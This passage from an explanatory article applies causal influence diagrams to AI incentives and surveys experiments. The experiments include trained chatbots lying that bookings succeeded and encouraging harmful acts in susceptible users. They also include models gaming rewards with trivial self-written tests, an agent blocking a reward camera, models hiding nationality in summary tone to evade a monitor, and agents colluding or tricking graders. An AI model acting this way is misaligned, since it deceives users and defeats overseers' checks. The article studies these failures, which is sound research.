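The developers rewarded the code reviewer for agreeing with the engineer. By that objective, the simulator is optimal on the harder snippets as well as the training ones, while the honest system departs from the objective on new snippets. Under the definition of goal misgeneralisation, it is therefore the honest system that misgeneralises, and the developers are in effect hoping for this helpful kind of misgeneralisation. In the proof of the impossibility theorem, truth is the intended goal and agreement is the rival, but the proof still works because the training data fit both goals equally well.

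A training diagram shows only the incentives that the training objective creates. The code reviewer's objective creates an incentive to predict verdicts, but the developers will be pleased if the system learns something else.

The gap can also stop a safety proof from applying to a trained system. One such proof shows that a recommender has no control incentive on its readers' later opinions if it is rewarded for clicks predicted from a frozen model of their original opinions. Suppose the developers train this recommender on simulated readers whose opinions never change. The polarising post then gets 0.3 clicks and the neutral post 0.5, whether the reward counts predicted or actual clicks. Because training doesn't distinguish between the two, the recommender may learn to pursue actual clicks. Among real readers, the polarising post makes half of them extreme and gets 0.6 actual clicks, so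 a recommender that knew this and pursued actual clicks would show the polarising post.

The proof about predicted clicks still holds. But a claim about the trained recommender needs a diagram whose utility is the recommender's own goal, and the training diagram does not show what that goal is.

### Inferring beliefs when the goal is known

Much more is known about what a capable agent must believe. *Robust agents learn causal world models*, by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, proves that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it.

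The proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent changes its decision. Take an invented agent that decides whether to carry an umbrella. It gets 1 point for carrying one in the rain or leaving it at home on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. It knows what the experimenter is doing but does not see the weather. With probability $q$ the experimenter forces the day to be dry, and otherwise leaves the weather alone. If the normal chance of rain is $p$, an optimal agent carries the umbrella as long as

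$$(1-q)\,p > 0.5.$$

If the agent stops carrying it at $q = 0.375$, then $p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8$. The experimenter can find causal arrows in a similar way. Lowering the air pressure moves the switching point, but forcing a barometer to read "low" does not, because barometers do not cause rain.

Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all diagrams that meet their assumptions, the optimal policies for all such changes determine the graph and the probabilities of every variable upstream of the utility. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the recovered model is approximate, with an error that grows in proportion to the shortfall. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after these changes.

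The theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, including those it does not observe. The best policy must also depend on how the environment behaves, and the agent's decision must not affect its utility through the environment. This last assumption excludes every diagram that admits a control incentive on an environment variable, because such an incentive requires a path from the decision through the variable to the utility. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment.

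The theorem covers only variables upstream of the utility, and this restriction matters for honesty. Friedl and colleagues restate the theorem as covering the whole environment. Their weather reporter answers questions about sunshine, which affects the measurements and may therefore be upstream of the reward. In the code reviewer's diagram above, however, correctness is a consequence of the code and has no path to the reward. A system could predict the engineer's verdict after every possible change without working out which snippets are correct, and it would then have no hidden knowledge to elicit. Whether the theorem guarantees such knowledge therefore depends on which way the analyst draws the arrow between code and correctness.

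The theorem also assumes that the agent's utility is known. Suppose the umbrella agent minds getting wet twice as much as carrying an umbrella on a dry day. It then carries one whenever the chance of rain is above one third, and the same switching point implies that $p$ is only 0.53. The experimenter could learn this preference by setting the chance of rain directly and observing where the agent switches. To do the same for the code reviewer, the developers would need snippets where they knew the engineer was wrong.

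### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

With fewer experiments, knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can infer from watching an agent in one environment. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to its own causal model, and that this model is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in that environment.

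In one example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and 40% of patients have blood pressure at level 1. Among these patients, treatment A succeeds half the time and treatment B always succeeds. Doctors now want to use the system for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at level 1.

The data show how the 40% of patients at level 1 respond, but not how the other 60% would respond if the drug moved them there. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit the data equally well. In one, treatment A would succeed for 20% of all patients on the drug and treatment B for 80%. In the other, A would succeed for 80% and B for 40%. The system may have learned either model, so an observer cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

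They also calculate how far its expectations could vary. In the worst case for treatment B, it fails for all of the unobserved 60% and treatment A succeeds for all of them. Treatment B's advantage is then

$$0.4 - (0.2 + 0.6) = -0.4.$$

Treatment B's advantage is 0.8 in the best case. Since the range includes zero, the observer cannot rule out either choice. If 90% of patients had been at level 1, with the same success rates, the worst case would be $0.9 - (0.45 + 0.1) = 0.35$, and the observer could be sure that the system would choose treatment B. Predictions therefore get better as the new conditions become more common in the data. If the system knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, the observer cannot rule out any choice from its past behaviour.

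An observer cannot determine some of the system's beliefs from data collected in the original environment, however much there is. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can never tell from such data whether a system considers its own decisions counterfactually fair, but can set bounds on how much harm the system believes its decisions cause.

The analysis so far fixes the agent's goal and varies its model of the world, whereas the proof of the honesty lemma fixes an accurate model and varies the goal. Bellot and colleagues briefly consider uncertainty about both the goal and the model. Suppose the medical system pursues its own notion of health, which agrees at least 90% of the time with a good result on the official measure. Treatment B's advantage could then be as low as −0.64, and treatment A's as low as −0.82. If the relation between the system's notion of health and the official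 measure is unknown, both limits fall to −1 and the observer can't rule anything out.

Friedl and colleagues say this analysis covers only goals that stay correlated with the official one after conditions change. Bellot and colleagues say they do not need to know the relation in the new conditions, because their limits already allow for that uncertainty. The code reviewer is a hard case on either account, because its training data contain none of the bugs that the engineer misses. Its perfect record on 1,000 snippets therefore places no limit on what it will say about the other 30. Behavioural tests of a system's intentions face the same difficulty unless they include cases where the possible goals lead to different actions.

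## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Incentive analysis describes agents that are good at a stated objective. Experiments with language models and game-playing agents show how well it describes the systems that training produces. Some systems act on an incentive that their training diagram admits, while others do not. Sometimes the behaviour appears even though training did not reward it.

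### Users who reward a lie

Companies can train a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developers had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. Each round of training made replies like the best-rated ones more likely and replies like the worst-rated ones less likely.

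In one of their four environments, a user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight. The booking tool returns an error, which the user cannot see. Williams and colleagues do not draw an influence diagram, but a natural one for this environment is

$$\text{tool error} \to \text{reply} \to \text{user's belief about the booking} \to \text{rating}.$$

The user's belief lies on the path from the reply to the rating, so the diagram admits a control incentive on it. The graph alone is not enough to predict a lie, because an honest reply also affects the rating by changing what the user believes. The prediction also depends on the fact that these users tend to give bad ratings when the chatbot reports an error. The chatbot therefore does best if the user never learns of the error. It gains nothing by trying to fix the booking, since no reply can make the tool work.

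Training produced this behaviour. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to act as if it had not yet tried to book, or to suggest that the user might not want to go after all. In two other environments, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and to agree with extreme political opinions.

The remaining environment has a longer path. Users ask whether they should try something harmful for the first time, and those who try it have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly:

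$$\text{first reply} \to \text{user's action} \to \text{user's experience} \to \text{later rating}.$$

The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this environment is unrealistic.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and the researchers found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They had designed the simulated users to reward this behaviour, so the study does not show how many real people would. But the training method only samples replies and reinforces the popular ones, and a model still learned to act on the incentive even though its earlier training discouraged such replies.

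### Two users in a hundred

Most people would probably not thank a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore also trained models in a setting where only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement. Each conversation began with some background about the user, which hinted at whether the chatbot could easily sway them. The diagram now has another branch:

$$\text{user's character} \to \text{background} \to \text{reply} \to \text{rating}, \qquad \text{user's character} \to \text{rating}.$$

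The background carries useful information about how the user will rate a reply, so the diagram admits a response incentive on the user's character. The trained chatbot did respond to the user's character, encouraging the susceptible users' harmful plans and giving everyone else sound advice.

Some invented numbers show why the small share of susceptible users offers so little protection. Suppose they approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of sound advice 40% of the time, while all other users approve of sound advice 80% of the time. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice has an average approval of

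$$0.98 \times 0.8 + 0.02 \times 0.4 = 0.792.$$

A chatbot that encourages only the susceptible users gets 0.802. The average gain is only 0.01, but the gain in a conversation with a susceptible user is 0.5. The background lets the chatbot treat the two groups differently, so it doesn't have to give up any approval from the other 98%.

Targeting also makes the behaviour hard to detect. After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the model did no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Those tests do not contain the cues that bring out the harmful replies.

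### A judge between the chatbot and its reward

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by having another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking environment, this stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about bookings. It learned instead to talk users out of the trip, which the judge often missed. The filter had dealt with one belief and left another route open:

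$$\text{reply} \to \text{user's wish to travel} \to \text{rating}.$$

Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did not help much with the chatbot that encouraged harmful plans, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

In an earlier post on human feedback, Ward and colleagues illustrated the general difficulty with a helper that examines an AI system's behaviour and advises a person on how to rate it. The person's preferences lie on a path from the behaviour to the rating, so the system still has an incentive to influence them. It also has an incentive to deceive the helper.

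Developers could instead inspect the network's internals and base their feedback on what they find. Ward and colleagues decide whether the decision node should then be the internals or the behaviour by considering what retraining would change. If people gave different feedback, retraining would change the internals, but behaviour would still follow from them in the same way. The internals are therefore the decision node. Since the developers' interpretation of the internals now affects the reward, the diagram admits an incentive to make them misleading.

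### Tests that are easy to pass

*MONA* describes a short-sighted training method that counts only an action's immediate reward and an overseer's approval. The method is meant to prevent plans in which one step makes it easier to earn an undeserved reward at a later step. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it.

In the coding experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first writes ten tests for a programming problem, then writes code to solve the problem. Another language model scores the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. The code earns a reward for the share of the model's own tests that it passes:

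$$\text{tests} \to \text{test score}, \qquad \text{tests} \to \text{share passed} \leftarrow \text{code}.$$

Under ordinary training, both rewards count when the model writes its tests, so the diagram admits an incentive to control the share of tests passed by writing easy ones. The short-sighted method counts only the test score at that step, which removes the path that this incentive requires.

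The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds. They told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it already solved such problems too well for training to show much improvement.

After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the models often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, every test used an already sorted list, and the code returned its input unchanged. Later, the models wrote code that returned a constant. They earned high rewards but did badly on separate, well-made tests. The short-sighted method gave lower measured rewards but better code, such as a call to Python's sorting function for the sorting problem.

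Both methods used the same rewards from the same scorers. Models trained with each method also tried writing easy tests during training, so a failure to discover this trick does not explain the short-sighted method's success.

The method removes a reason to write bad tests but doesn't give the model a strong reason to write good ones. A correct set of tests earns at most 0.1 at the first step, whether the tests are varied or trivial. Suppose the model's code would pass 60% of the varied tests and all the trivial ones. Ignoring the small penalty for long code, ordinary training would then give a total reward of 0.7 for the varied tests and 1.1 for the trivial ones, while the short-sighted method would give 0.1 for either. Trivial tests might even score slightly better under the short-sighted method, because they are easier to get right. The model's varied tests therefore probably came partly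 from what it had learned before the experiment.

The path from the code to the share of tests passed also remains, so the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. This takes only one step, and *MONA* does not claim to prevent it.

### Blocking the camera

The camera experiment uses a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, because the designers want only one box in the hole. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can get both boxes in. This is reward-input tampering, and in ordinary reinforcement learning the diagram contains the path

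$$\text{push} \to \text{camera's view} \to \text{episode continues} \to \text{second reward}.$$

The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. Agents that looked far enough ahead blocked the camera, while an agent that considered only its next reward and the overseer's approval pushed one box into the hole and left the camera alone.

Between these extremes, some agents optimised over several steps and still behaved well. Their diagrams already contain a path from an action through later states to later rewards, so an incentive to block the camera is possible. But blocking it takes many moves to increase reward, and these agents' horizons were too short to make it worthwhile. When the researchers changed the grid so that the agent needed two or three boxes to block the view, the agent could optimise over more steps before it started blocking the camera.

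The researchers also started training from an agent that always blocked the camera. The short-sighted method made the agent stop, so the method can remove a habit as well as prevent one. The simulated overseer made this easier than real supervision would be, because they had calculated its approval from a policy that already performed the task as intended. When they added random noise to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably.

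The designers of the grid know that a box can block the camera, but in a larger system they may not know what an agent can reach. According to OpenAI, some of its agents changed evaluation settings and obtained private grading code in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which found that agents in separate sandboxes had coordinated efforts to trick their scorer. An analyst who assumed that the agents were isolated would have left out the arrow from their actions to the grader and concluded that they had no incentive to interfere with it.

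### Approval from a simulated future

A third experiment in *MONA* shows how an incentive can return through the overseer. A language model first summarises a loan application, then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. In the generated data, the applicant's nationality always predicts the right answer, while income minus expenses predicts it 70% of the time. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the summary.

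Ordinary training produced models that scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. They had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, the summary described the Welsh applicant's income as comfortably above her debts but expressed doubts about the English applicant. When the researchers changed the nationality in the applications and kept the old answers, these models' scores fell sharply. Models trained with the short-sighted method scored about 0.4, and the change did not affect their scores.

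The researchers then replaced the monitor's rating with a more informed kind of approval. A frozen model read each summary and made a loan decision, and the summary earned approval if that decision was right. Even under the short-sighted method, the model now learned to put nationality into the tone of its summaries:

$$\text{summary} \to \text{frozen model's decision} \to \text{approval}.$$

The theorem about later states still holds because the real loan decision is not on this path, but the simulated decision is, and it rewards the same trick. The method therefore works only if approval depends on whether a step looks sensible to the overseer, and not on how well it turns out. As a result, the model will also miss good strategies that the overseer does not understand. *MONA* gives the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts thought was a mistake but that turned out to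 be brilliant.

### Incentives that training left unused

Training does not teach agents to exploit every opportunity for reward. In an experiment that *MONA* leaves out of its main results, two language model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each had a limit for every auction and earned the difference between that limit and the price it paid. Each had the higher limit in half the auctions, so they could both have profited by taking turns to win for a penny, but they did not learn to do this.

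The agents sometimes tried to cooperate under ordinary training, and their rewards rose sharply when they did. Some told each other their limits, and others used a code, opening with a bid of 0.0001 if their limit was high and 0.01 if it was low. But they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under the short-sighted method. The researchers think their complicated training set-up was the most likely cause.

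Another possible explanation is that the agents have an incentive to cooperate only as a pair, because an agent that holds back gains nothing if the other keeps bidding up to its limit. As with the two agents that can both settle on a worse choice, the control incentive criterion does not establish whether either agent will act on this incentive.

Williams and colleagues found something similar in longer conversations. If training counts ratings up to ten steps later, an early reply has more paths to earning reward by changing the user. They found no significant increase in harm compared with counting one or two steps, and attributed this to unstable training. Neither result is good evidence of safety, because a better training method might exploit opportunities that these methods missed.

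### Behaviour that training did not reward

In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model earned points for mentioning nationality. It still avoided mentioning nationality and conveyed it through tone. The model had an incentive to use nationality, because doing so improved its loan decisions, but no longer had an incentive to hide it. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training, and that this shaped which summaries it tried.

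The accidental experiment shows that the model did not need the monitor's penalty to hide nationality. A reader who saw only the original experiment could easily have concluded that the monitor had taught the model to do this, and the diagram supports that explanation because the penalty lies on a path from the summary to the reward.

Williams and colleagues found something similar when they asked their trained chatbots to reason before replying. They had not used such reasoning in training, so it had never been rewarded. Yet the reasoning almost always justified the harmful reply, usually on the grounds that the reply was good for the user, and sometimes misread the user's situation to do so. Harmful behavior learned in training also often appeared in environments where the chatbot had not been trained.

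A proof that training creates no incentive for some behaviour does not rule out these effects. *MONA* warns that a model may carry out a harmful plan over several steps because of a "character" it acquired elsewhere, or because the first step happens to earn an immediate reward.

### Testing what a system intends

A model that changes a user's beliefs may do so to increase its reward or as a side effect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these cases by defining what it means for an agent to intend an outcome. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance money intends to get the money, because he would not start the fire if he were going to be paid anyway. He does not intend to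 destroy his neighbour's car, even if he knows the fire will reach it.

In a structural causal influence model, let $\pi$ be the agent's policy and $\hat\pi$ an alternative. The central condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi}}\big],$$

where the right side gives the variables $\mathbf{Y}$ the values they would have had under $\pi$. An agent may have several reasons for acting, so $\mathbf{Y}$ can contain more than one variable, but it must not contain any that the condition does not need. The full definition can also fix a variable in some circumstances and leave it alone in others, which excludes outcomes that would have happened anyway.

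The lecturer from the first section shows how intent differs from a control incentive. In the original example, keeping the lecture offline gives an expected score of 68. If the lecturer could go online and keep the offline attendance, the score would be 50 + 18 + 10 = 78. Because this is at least as high as 68, the lecturer intends students to attend. In the version where a recording is worth 30 points, the lecturer goes online and gets 80. Staying offline with the poor attendance of an online lecture would give only 50, which is less than 80, so the lecturer does not intend poor attendance. Both versions have a control incentive on attendance, but only the first lecturer acts in order to affect attendance.

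Ward and colleagues prove that intention nevertheless has the same graphical criterion as a control incentive, and that the criterion is again sound and complete.

### From definition to experiment

The definition refers to the agent's own model of the world and utility, which an observer usually cannot see. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural test, in which the observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent acts differently. They prove that the test agrees with the definition if the agent acts optimally after every such intervention and keeps to its policy only when that is strictly better than the alternative.

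They apply the test to agents that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs through a level to reach a coin. The training diagram is

$$\text{movement} \to \text{coin} \to \text{reward},$$

which admits a control incentive on getting the coin. In one version of training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it directly in front of the trained agent, the agent kept running to the end. It had not intended to get the coin, although the coin was the only thing that training rewarded. This is a case of goal misgeneralisation, and also a clear example of an incentive that a trained system does not act on. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its route, so by this test it intended to get them.

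Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4. They told it to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped once the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple instead. By their test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

Another conversation gave a misleading result. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user the recipe. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew the recipe. A control that named the explosive without mentioning the user's knowledge would show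 whether the name alone caused the refusal, as the apple did for the banana.

Later work has not removed this difficulty. Williams and colleagues say that their chatbots' reasoning, taken at face value, would look like evidence of an intention to manipulate, but that it may not reflect how a model actually reaches its reply. A cleaner test could be to retrain the chatbot with simulated users who believe they have a booking whatever it tells them, and see whether it still learns to lie. If it did not, that would suggest that the original training produced the lies because of their effect on users' beliefs.

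### Promises that change nothing

People also try to influence language models by promising them rewards. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, argues that such promises are not incentives unless they change the agent's available actions or payoffs. If two schemes leave an agent with the same available actions and the same payoff for each, its optimal action is the same under both, because it faces the same optimisation problem. A budget that the agent cannot spend, or a permission that does not unlock any tool, therefore does not change its optimal action.

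The agent's beliefs about the world must stay the same too, and Su lists information as a separate way that text can affect behaviour. In an influence diagram, an empty promise is an observation that gives the agent no information about its utility. Like gender in the grade predictor's diagram, it is nonrequisite, so an optimal policy can ignore it but need not.

Su tested this with 60 office tasks, such as finding a meeting time or answering questions about documents. Half the prompts were neutral, and half falsely stated that the model's bonus and continued employment depended on success. The same model, with the same resources, solved 90% of the tasks after the neutral prompt and 87% after the prompt with false incentives, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62).

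This is weak evidence that promises have no effect. The model solved nearly all the tasks other than the 15 scheduling tasks, where its success rates were 60% and 53%, and Su ran each combination only once. Sending the more valuable tasks to a stronger model and allowing a second attempt after any failure raised success to 100% at 4.8 times the cost. But this changed which model did much of the work, so it doesn't show that either model responded to an incentive.

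Su's argument also takes the agent's goal as given, but a prompt can change a language model's goal. GPT-4 gained nothing when the user said "banana", yet it pursued that result because its developers had trained it to follow instructions. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) used influence diagrams as prompts by having a model draw a diagram of its task and consult it before acting. On a test involving risky code, GPT-4o refused 47% of the tasks with the diagram and 31% with only a safety reminder.
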